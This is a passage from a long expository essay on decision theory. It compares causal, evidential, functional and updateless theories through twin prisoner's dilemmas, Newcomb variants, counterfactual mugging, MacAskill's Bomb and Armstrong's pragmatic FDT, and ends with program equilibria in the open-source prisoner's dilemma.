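| Superrationality | The game has one rational answer and both players will find it | The other player is less rational, or the game is not symmetric |
| EDT | The agent's cooperation is evidence of the other's | The agent already knows the other's move, or is certain of her own |
| LDT | Both moves depend on one function | The other's move depends on something else |

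### How much likeness is enough?

Few partners are perfect twins. There are two simple ways to describe an imperfect one, and they seem to give very different answers.

In the matching model, the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability *p* and the opposite move otherwise. The two options are then worth:

Cooperate: *p* × $1,000,000

Defect: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

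Cooperating is better when *p* × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.5005. One-boxing under EDT has the same threshold, as it should if the two problems have the same structure.

In the shared-procedure model, the other player runs the agent's procedure with probability *q*. Otherwise she decides independently and cooperates with some probability *r*:

Cooperate: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000

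Defect: $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000

The terms containing *r* are the same in both lines, so they cancel. Cooperating is better when *q* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so *q* only has to exceed 0.001.

Cooperation requires better-than-even odds of a match in one model but only one chance in a thousand of a shared procedure in the other. The thresholds differ because *p* and *q* have different baselines. In the matching model, a failure to match means that the other player does the *opposite*, which punishes cooperation and rewards defection. At *p* = 0.5, these failures exactly balance the matches, so the agent's choice makes no difference to the other's chance of cooperating. In the shared-procedure model, the choice makes no difference at *q* = 0.

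With these payoffs, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her. She should therefore cooperate if doing so goes with a rise of more than 0.001 in the other player's chance of cooperating. In the matching model the rise is 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when *p* is above 0.5005. In the shared-procedure model the rise is *q*, so the threshold is *q* = 0.001, which is equivalent to *p* = 0.5005.

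An LDT agent who is unsure whether her partner reasons as she does should use the shared-procedure model, because players can match without either move depending on the other's procedure. Suppose 90% of people cooperate, each for her own reasons. Two strangers will then match 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent who puts 0.82 into the matching model will cooperate and lose $1,000 as a result, because the stranger's chance of cooperating is 90% whatever she does. Her *q* is zero, so she should defect. An EDT agent who calculates carefully also avoids this mistake, because she finds that the stranger is equally likely to cooperate given either of her own acts.

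The matching model suits some cases, such as Newcomb's problem. When the predictor is wrong, it has predicted the opposite of what the agent does, and FDT's graph of the problem represents the predictor's errors this way.

The low threshold comes from the payoffs. With Hofstadter's payoffs of $3, $1, $5 and $0, *q* has to exceed one third if players who don't share the agent's procedure always defect, and one half if they always cooperate. An FDT agent among his twenty acquaintances would have needed good evidence that many of them thought as she did. In the million-dollar game she needs very little evidence, but her choice depends on a number she can barely estimate. She could hardly learn whether *q* is 0.0005 or 0.002 by talking to the other player.

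Identical copies of a computer program are the clearest real case of a high *q*. Experimenters have begun to test whether language models treat a near-copy differently from an unrelated agent. Programs that can read one another's code can also cooperate by making their moves depend on what they read.

### Voting

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions and do not regard voting as irrational. The same arithmetic explains why. Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at $100 and the time it takes to vote at $5, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Under CDT, her vote is worth a hundredth of a cent, so she stays home.

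Now suppose that 100,000 supporters of the same candidate use the same procedure to decide whether to vote. If it returns "vote", all of them turn out and raise the candidate's chance of winning by roughly ten percentage points. That is worth $10 to the voter, and voting still costs her only $5, so she votes. If the others have the same stakes, counting everyone's costs would not change the answer, because each of them also gains $10 for $5.

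The result depends on who belongs to the group. People who support the agent's candidate may decide quite differently from her whether to vote, out of habit or duty, or because a friend is driving to the polling station. Her reasoning has no bearing on whether they turn out. Some people who do decide as she does will support the other candidate. If the group splits evenly, its votes cancel and each member would do better to save the $5. LDT therefore gives a reason to vote only to someone whose group is large and mostly supports her candidate, and nobody has a good method for counting such a group.

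### What counts as the same procedure?

So far, we have assumed that there is a fact about whether someone else runs the agent's procedure, even if she is unsure of it. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is such a fact. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a calculator from a foreign land that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when we expect none. Given 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336.

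This calculator may be running a different algorithm, one that works out the sum and then reverses the sign. Or it may be running the same algorithm in a different notation, if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm a machine runs depends on how somebody interprets its symbols, and not just on the physical process. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so FDT would recommend one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

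MacAskill points out that most philosophical accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation allow one system to carry out a great many at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to correspond to the agent's decision procedure, so when she imagined her procedure returning something else, she would have to imagine a different economy too. A stricter account can rule this out. David Chalmers, for example, requires the system's internal states to cause one another in the same pattern as the steps of the computation, and an economy is very unlikely to do this for a human decision. But a predictor who reaches the right forecast by a different route might fail the same test, and FDT must count that predictor as carrying out the agent's procedure.

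MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. Suppose that a trait tends to make people take one box and also, through a purely physical process, leads to money being in the box. This is like the lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that an onlooker checks for the trait and puts the money in. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one box because somebody is now making a prediction, and he finds this arbitrary. The onlooker could be anyone from a sophisticated reasoner to someone who barely understands the task, and somewhere in that range a tiny change would reverse the advice.

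FDT's advice does not change when the onlooker appears, because an onlooker who only checks for a trait is like the predictor who looks at eye colour. The agent should still take both boxes. But the advice must change somewhere between reading a trait and simulating a mind, so a narrower version of the objection remains.

MacAskill argues that this answer also makes FDT recommend two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, though one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt it. A predictor could rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, on the agent's past choices, or on having painted the transparent box her favourite colour, and he thinks most ways of predicting someone are like these. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the conclusion for the predictor who goes by nationality, since that forecast and the choice do not depend on the same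 function. Neal's example of a predictor who goes by category makes this easier to accept, because the participant there gives up $1,000 for nothing by taking one box. The conclusion is a problem mainly for people who favoured one-boxing however the predictor worked.

### Prediction by gene and by simulation

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). In the example, a gene has a 99.9% correlation with taking both boxes. One predictor puts $3,000 in the first box if the agent lacks the gene. Another simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and puts in the $3,000 if the simulation takes one box. The second box always holds $1,000. The simulation is wrong in exactly the cases where the gene and the choice don't match, so the two predictors always make the same prediction.

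According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses the gene test and one box if it uses the simulation. This violates the seemingly obvious principle that an agent's choice should not depend on which method the predictor uses if both methods always give the same forecast. If both predictors sent their forecasts at once, and the first to arrive determined what went in the box, surely it wouldn't matter which arrived first.

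The case is less damaging than it looks, because "always" can be read in two ways. On one reading, the forecasts would agree whatever the agent chose, so the simulation would still have forecast two boxes if an agent with the gene had taken one. Its forecast then depends on her gene and not her reasoning, so FDT recommends taking both boxes against either predictor, which satisfies the principle.

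Or it might mean only that the forecasts agree in every case that actually comes up. Then FDT can give two different answers, but the principle is no longer obvious. A thermometer and a printed card may both read 20°C all day, but only the thermometer would have shown 15°C in a colder room. That difference could matter to someone deciding what to do. A defender of EDT will reply that only the actual pattern of agreement is evidence, so the disagreement is again about what the agent should hold fixed.

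Bentham's Bulldog raises a harder question about partners who are similar but not identical, such as the agent's brother, or two successive versions of the language model Claude. It makes sense to ask how likely the other is to cooperate *given* that the agent does. But FDT requires a measure of dependence beyond this conditional probability, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no privileged way to define it.

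The objection can also be stated as a paradox. Suppose another player has been psychologically identical to the agent up to the moment of the game, and then defects. It seems the agent should defect too. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they are not, so she should defect. An FDT agent can escape by asking whether the two could still differ at the moment of choice. If they could, a shared past does not make the other player a twin in the relevant sense. Otherwise, the other's defection already shows what the agent's own procedure returns. She cannot respond to it, and she would have done better only if the procedure had returned "cooperate" to both.

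### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 Stuart Armstrong, who has published academic work on decision theory, proposed a version of FDT that does not need a general definition of "the same algorithm". He calls it pragmatic FDT. The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she expects from it. This is her default.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere in the world that probably correspond to her own decision process.
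3. For each one, she finds the best plan on the assumption that her choice also sets what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real. With the remaining probability, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If the best of these plans beats the default, she adopts it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The correspondence in the second step is an *isomorphism*, here a way of relabelling one process's inputs and outputs so that they become the other's. If f is her procedure, g is the other process and φ is the relabelling, the test is whether φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)). Running her procedure and relabelling the output must give the same result as relabelling the input and running the other process.

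The foreign calculator passes easily. The relabelling keeps each sum the same and adds or removes a minus sign in the answer. Anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, without deciding what the minus sign means. Twins in red and blue rooms also pass, if swapping the colours is enough to turn one twin's situation into the other's.

A relabelling does not have to cover everything. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer and differ in all other ways, which is enough if the agent is deciding about such an offer. But she must be able to use the correspondence, which means knowing which of her outputs goes with which event and how those events affect her. Armstrong answers the example of the US economy by saying that nobody has produced a usable correspondence between it and a person's brain, or any reason to expect one.

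He thinks people already know how to look for correspondences. Exact copies need almost no checking, and neither does the same code running on two machines, barring hardware faults. When an agent is comparing two different programs for the same task, or a process she can't see inside, she can try many inputs and search hard for one that produces different outputs. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can ask for randomised trials, which would expose a forecast based on a gene.

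In the twin game, suppose the agent expects any player who does not share her procedure to defect. Defecting, her default, is then worth $1,000. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the correspondence is real, so it is the better choice when that probability exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as before.

Armstrong replies to the charge of sudden changes by considering a range of predictors. If the predictor goes by nationality, the agent should take both boxes, because no plan of hers can change where she comes from. A Scot who still takes one box overestimates the predictor. A perceptive human predictor has some real connection to the agent's reasoning but can't follow it closely, and Armstrong thinks she should usually still take both. Against a true simulator, she should take one. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she does best by taking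 one box there and two in reality. The advice changes twice along this range, each time because she can use a different correspondence between her reasoning and the prediction.

The weighting in his third step is a better reply than the range. As a predictor grows cruder, the probability of a usable correspondence falls gradually, and the value of taking one box falls with it. Taking two boxes eventually becomes better, but the options are worth almost the same near the point where that happens, so it matters little which side of it she is on. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella also switches at some exact chance of rain, and nobody treats that as a reason not to carry one.

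The same weighting is hard to reconcile with what Armstrong says about the perceptive human. If the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000, an agent who otherwise expects box B to be empty should take one box once the probability of a usable correspondence exceeds 0.001. With a good judge of character, that probability would seem to be much higher. Armstrong's advice fits the weighting better when the two prizes are closer in size.

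Pragmatic FDT answers MacAskill's calculator example, but it is less ambitious than FDT. Armstrong accepts that FDT as originally stated relies on a notion of sameness that nobody has defined. In his version, what an agent should do depends on which correspondences she can find and check, so two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently. An agent who finds none follows CDT, even if she has missed a real one. He also accepts that a predictor could defeat the method by rewarding the agent for choosing her second-best option. In the third step, she must still suppose that her choice sets what happens in the other room, the supposition Lewis rejected.

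## Should an agent keep to a policy after learning that it will lose by it?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without seeing what is in box B. In two well-known variants, she sees first. She already has the benefit when she chooses, and only has to decide whether to pay for it.

The first variant is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, standing at the cash machine, should she pay?

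A CDT agent keeps the money, because paying gains her nothing more. An EDT agent also keeps it, because she already knows she is in the city, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents could have foreseen this in the desert, so neither could honestly have promised to pay, and the driver would almost always have left them there.

Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box on seeing both full. When they see two full boxes, CDT and EDT agents take both, while an FDT agent takes only box B.

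Yudkowsky and Soares have her calculate as follows. Seeing the full box doesn't change the probabilities she uses to compare her options. It tells her which output she is choosing, namely the one her procedure returns for the input "full". Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty. The two possible outputs are then worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + *q* × $10

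Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

She has no reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, so *q* is 1 and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000. If her procedure returned "both boxes", she would see a full box only when the predictor made a mistake.

She is sure that the box is full, even though she may seem not to believe her own eyes. She is comparing ways of responding to a full box, and one of them would usually have left her with an empty box.

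Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because the prospect of dying in the desert is vivid and cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for FDT, since gratitude may be why paying seems rational.

They also give arguments that don't rely on intuition. An EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb's problem. With it on, she faces the ordinary version, takes one box and expects $990,000, compared with $11,000 without it. It is odd for a theory of rational choice to imply that an agent should pay up to $979,000 to avoid free, accurate information.

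Another argument starts from the claim that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box if warned in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to bind oneself, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists reject this step, as they do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. They thereby give up the principle of Dynamic Consistency. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, this principle holds that if you judge a sequence of acts to be your best strategy, rationality should allow you to carry it out.

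### The counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker gets something for her $1,000, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent would get nothing for paying. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She did not know about the arrangement before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

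An agent following UDT finds the policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities she held before observing anything, and then does whatever that policy assigns to what she has observed.

| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

So a UDT agent hands over the $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse, although according to LessWrong both would have agreed to the deal if offered it before the toss. A TDT agent also refuses, because she updates on the result of the toss before she compares outputs, so her calculation leaves out the $10,000.

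Dynamic Consistency alone does not require her to pay, because she never made a plan. UDT requires much more than the principle does, since she must carry out the plan she *would* have made if she had known about the game. Someone who thinks people should stick to their plans can still deny that they are bound by plans they never had a chance to make.

She also can't justify paying by supposing that another version of her collects the prize. In his postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in almost all worlds and the $10,000 exists only in a possibility that did not come about. Without this condition, a reader might pay for the sake of a luckier self, because in one interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome of a random event happens in some world.

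One reader of Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. In that case, Omega would tell you that it would have given you $10,000, but had found that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish that you were someone who pays. Before the toss, this meeting was as likely as the one in which Omega asks you to pay.

Another reader objected by inventing No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* that of meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. A UDT agent who meets Omega can't disregard No-mega because it hasn't turned up, since that would be updating. She has to use the probabilities she assigned to each beforehand. Under UDT, therefore,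 paying isn't always the right policy, and whether she should pay can depend on how likely she used to think situations were that she now knows she is not in.

A UDT agent still responds to evidence. In an example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a higher score for more accurate probabilities. What it says after seeing one red ball affects its score only in cases where the first ball was red. In those cases, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so its best policy is to say 4/9, just as an agent who updates would. The two kinds of agent can choose differently only when the response to one observation affects what happens in cases where the agent observes something else. In the mugging, what the agent would do on tails affects what she gets on heads.

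### From acts to policies

Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, pays the mugger even though it chooses an output only for the input it receives, rather than comparing whole policies. Dai models the mugging as a program in which one branch runs the agent directly and the other runs Omega's prediction of the agent. A single output affects both branches, so choosing the best output is enough.

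It isn't enough when several copies of the agent receive different inputs and need to coordinate. Suppose someone copies the agent and tells one copy that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Both get $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Copy 1 asks what would follow if her procedure returned A for the input "1". That depends on what it returns for the input "2", which her question leaves open. If she thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, each of her own options is worth $5. If she assumes that copy 2 will think as she does and reach the same answer, both options are worth nothing. Making one successful arrangement slightly better than the other would break the tie, but she would still need some reason to expect copy 2 to do her part in it.

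UDT 1.1, Dai's revision of February 2010, has the agent set her number aside and compare complete policies first. There are four. Two give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing. The other two, "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2", are worth $10 to each copy. She picks one of these and only then looks up her own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as:

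EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories of the world, E. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(*f*, E) is the probability the agent assigns to that history, supposing she follows *f*. She chooses the policy with the highest total, *f*\*, and responds to an input X with *f*\*(X). The calculation of *f*\* does not use X, so both copies do the same calculation and get the same policy.

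They must also choose the same policy when two are equally good. This is easy to overlook with two copies, but it matters a great deal in larger games. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, November 2026) describes one in which a thousand identical, deterministic agents each decide whether to pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and the volunteers get nothing back. If all the agents have the same observations, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each or none does, so they should all stay out.

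In a variant of the problem, each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000. CDT and EDT agents still do not volunteer. According to loops, an FDT agent who chooses single acts probably doesn't either, because she treats the agents with other numbers as independent of her. But an FDT agent who chooses policies can pick "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". Before she takes her own number into account, the expected value of this policy is 0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1, or almost exactly $999,000.

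The agents do better by using their numbers than by randomising, because with randomising sometimes nobody volunteers and usually several people do. If they had no numbers but could randomise, their best policy would be for each to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which is worth roughly $992,000 to each.

There are a thousand equally good policies, one for each possible volunteer, and FDT does not specify how to choose among them. Agents who all follow FDT may therefore break the tie differently unless they are identical. Suppose agent 1 thinks the highest number should volunteer, while agent 1,000 thinks the lowest should. If everyone else also follows one of these two rules, nobody volunteers and they all get nothing. So sharing a decision theory is not enough for coordination if the theory leaves such choices open.

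The agent who volunteers is much like someone who meets Omega after the coin lands tails. She pays because she would have gained if she had been given a different number. As loops notes, an agent who already knew her number and knew that the tie would go against her would not want to become an FDT agent. Unlike in the mugging, the winners here are real people. Each agent cares only about her own money, so the volunteer makes 999 others rich for a reason that has nothing to do with their welfare.

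### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Omega could use a distant digit of π instead of a coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and pays her $10,000 if the digit is odd and she would have paid on even. Before she calculates the digit, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. Then she calculates the digit and finds that it is even. An agent who still pays is *logically updateless*. She judges policies by the probabilities she held before she observed the world or did the mathematics.

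Updatelessness about a coin is fairly easy to define. The agent goes back to the probabilities she had before the toss, when both results were consistent with everything else she knew. This doesn't work for the digit, because standard probability theory gives every provable statement probability one, so a standard prior already settles whether the digit is even. To give "odd" a probability of one half, the prior has to represent a reasoner who has not yet worked out the digit.

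It is then unclear how much she should have thought before choosing her policy. If she chooses too early, she may not have worked out what Omega would do or even which policy pays more. If she waits too long, she will know the digit and see no reason to pay. Two agents with the same goals and evidence could choose differently because one fixed her policy after a second of thought and the other after an hour. To value the $10,000, she also has to suppose that the digit is odd while keeping enough of mathematics for Omega to make its prediction.

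Dai's post lists reasoning under logical uncertainty as an open problem. The problem extends beyond examples about π, because an agent can also learn about other agents by calculation. If she predicts an opponent by running its code, she learns a mathematical fact about that code. A theory that rules out updating on the results of coin flips, but has no settled rule for facts like this, leaves out many of the cases LDT was meant for.

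### Bomb

An agent who keeps to her policy with Omega loses only $100. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb, in which she stands to lose much more. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. It reported in a note that it had predicted Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

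MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left. To see why, assume that the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note, and let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars:

Take Right: −$100

Take Left: −D × 10⁻²⁴

Unless the predictor errs, which is rare, an agent whose policy is Right finds a bomb and pays $100, and an agent whose policy is Left finds the box empty and pays nothing. If D is $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, Left has an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Left remains the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Right would be better if the agent treated death as infinitely bad, but then she should also never cross a road to save $100, because crossing carries some risk of death.

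Left is clearly the better policy on the numbers, but the agent in the story is looking at a bomb. MacAskill appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows both the state of the world and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. Someone might object that she can never be completely certain about the bomb, but MacAskill answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

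Guaranteed Payoffs is very plausible, and Bomb illustrates it most vividly. But the principle also forbids the hitchhiker from paying the driver once she is safe in the city, because she then knows exactly what will happen if she pays and if she doesn't. Anyone who thinks paying is rational must already reject or limit the principle. Bomb has the same structure, although rejecting the principle is much harder to accept there.

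The usual defence of Left is that we should judge a policy rather than a single act. MacAskill compares decision theories with moral theories on this point. Rule-consequentialism evaluates sets of rules by their results and calls an act right if it conforms to the best set. UDT likewise evaluates policies by their results and judges an act by whether it conforms to the best policy. One could instead evaluate both policies and acts directly, and say that Left is the best policy to have but a terrible act to perform. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear which of these FDT is meant to assess.

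In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks the merits of a policy stop mattering once the agent knows what situation it is in. If someone is already being blackmailed and can escape ruin by paying $1, he considers it irrelevant that a person who never pays would probably not have been blackmailed, because that better situation "isn't on the table". Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls FDT's advice in such cases insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

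Armstrong, who proposed pragmatic FDT, makes Left easier to understand by turning Bomb into a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to restore them. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the extortionist has wasted an attack and risked police attention. The extortionist therefore attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that never pays loses its files only in the rare case that the extortionist misjudges it. Armstrong accepts that loss as part of following a good policy. He thinks the dispute is an old one in game theory, about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer worthwhile, and that arguing over the word "rational" will not settle it.

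The comparison explains how a policy of taking Left could be valuable, but it does less to justify taking Left once the agent is facing the bomb. A real company might refuse partly to discourage the next attack. In MacAskill's case the predictor is dead and the agent is alone, so the agent has no such reason.

One can also accept FDT's advice without calling Left a rational choice, by treating FDT and UDT as theories of *commitment*. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can help, so on this view an agent should resolve now to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. If she later takes Left, she does so out of loyalty to her earlier self, and she can admit that it is bad for her. Whether a person could keep such a resolution when facing a bomb is a psychological question.

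This seems a reasonable way to divide the subject, but it does not give a CDT agent a reason to follow FDT everywhere. By her standards, a resolution is worth making only for what it causes, so she has reason to cover only predictions that people make *after* she resolves. If Bomb's predictor ran its simulation before she made her resolution, and did not foresee it, CDT gives her no reason to include Bomb in it.

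### Procreation

Schwarz has another counterexample, in which commitment does not help. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he is sure that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if he is miserable.

Suppose he values his life at 100 without a child and 60 with one, and never having existed counts as 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same function as his own. If the function returns "have a child", he gets 60. If it returns "don't", he was never born with probability *r*, so that output is worth (1 − *r*) × 100. Under FDT, he should have the child whenever *r* is above 0.4, even though he knows he exists.

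The son's existence differs from the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor responds to what the agent herself would do. The father did not predict his son's choice; he only used the same theory. An engineer designing the son to have a good life would make him refuse, since nothing about the son's design could affect whether his father had children. The son could not have committed himself in time either. So the argument that FDT agents act as they would have wanted to commit themselves, which works for the hitchhiker, fails here. Only the twin argument remains, with the father as the twin and the result of his choice already known.

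A defender could question whether father and son have the same input. The son's reasoning includes a belief about his father, so their inputs match only if the father believed the same about the grandfather. Some ancestor must have had a father who did not follow FDT, and that ancestor's function receives a different input. This may lower *r*, but the problem remains, because Schwarz needs only a significant chance that father and son choose alike. A defender who accepts the example has to say that a man should make himself miserable to secure a birth he knows has already happened.

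### Can CDT justify the policy that is best in advance?

Neal's participant took one box because she might have been the predictor's simulation. Her reasoning suggests a simpler way for CDT to reach the best policies, without any of this, if the agent has suitable *self-locating beliefs*, which are beliefs about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far this idea extends in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

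Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right only 75% of the time. In advance, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills box B at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent might therefore be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Under a rule called *generalised thirding*, she divides her confidence in proportion to the number of copies of herself she expects in each situation, so each possibility gets a third. Even under CDT, taking one box rather than both then has an expected gain of ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667.

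Cooper and colleagues prove that this works for a wide range of problems, even when the predictor does not run simulations. Other parts of the world may depend on the agent's policy in complicated ways, as long as the dependence is differentiable, which roughly means that small changes in her probabilities have smooth effects. In such problems, there are self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits the policy that is best in advance. They measure "best in advance" as EDT would, by conditioning on the policy. CDT "permits" a policy if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in acting differently. For some problems in which the dependence jumps, they show that no reasonable self-locating beliefs achieve this.

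But CDT may also permit other policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who must decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and who counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The twin's chance of cooperating each time rises with Dorothea's along a curve. CDT permits Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of about 88%, which is the best policy and is worth about 2.19 units of utility. It also permits her never to cooperate, which is worth 2.08, and to cooperate with a probability of about 36%, which is the worst policy and is worth 1.68. CDT permits a mixture of the two moves wherever neither move looks better to her. This happens where the curve of her expected utility is flat, which includes its lowest point as well as its highest.

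Bomb has the same difficulty. MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation, so suppose that the agent can't rule out being the simulated one and cares only about what happens to the real one. If she expects to take Left, a real agent with her policy would see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Left then causes the predictor to leave the real Left box empty, and CDT recommends it. If she expects to take Right, the real agent almost always sees a bomb too, so she has about an even chance of being real and should not risk burning to death to save $100. CDT therefore permits either policy, depending on which one she already expects to follow, but it permits only Right if she knows that she is real.

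## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

Arguments about twins and predictors usually assume that one agent can predict another. Computer programs can do this by reading each other's source code. In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The programs play once, with the same payoffs as the twins: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector.

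A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by changing only their own program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium. Programs that read each other's code make other equilibria possible.

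### Cooperating with an exact copy

The twin argument assumes that the two players are alike. In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that checks:

*If the opponent's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces this program, now usually called CliqueBot, to four separate works, from R. Preston McAfee in 1984 to Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The program can refer to its own code because of Kleene's theorem about self-describing programs.

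Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets $1,000,000. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most $1,000. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

But changing a single character breaks it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of adding a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. The new program does exactly what the old one did, but its text is different, so the two defect against each other. Two people who each wrote a CliqueBot without consulting each other would almost certainly get $1,000. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to trust.

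Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce a very wide range of outcomes, a kind of result called a folk theorem. For any pair of average payoffs that the players could get by some choice of moves, random ones included, some program equilibrium produces those payoffs if each player gets more than the other could hold her down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that floor is $1,000. Both players get much more than that when they both cooperate, but they also do in a lopsided deal where one program always cooperates and the other does so half the time. The first program's author then averages $500,000 and the second's $1,000,500. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will end up in, or whether one of them could get the better deal by threatening the other.

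### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that can cooperate without having the same source code. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

FairBot looks for its proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Statements about numbers can encode claims about what a program will output and claims about what PA can prove. The notation □P stands for "PA has a proof of P".

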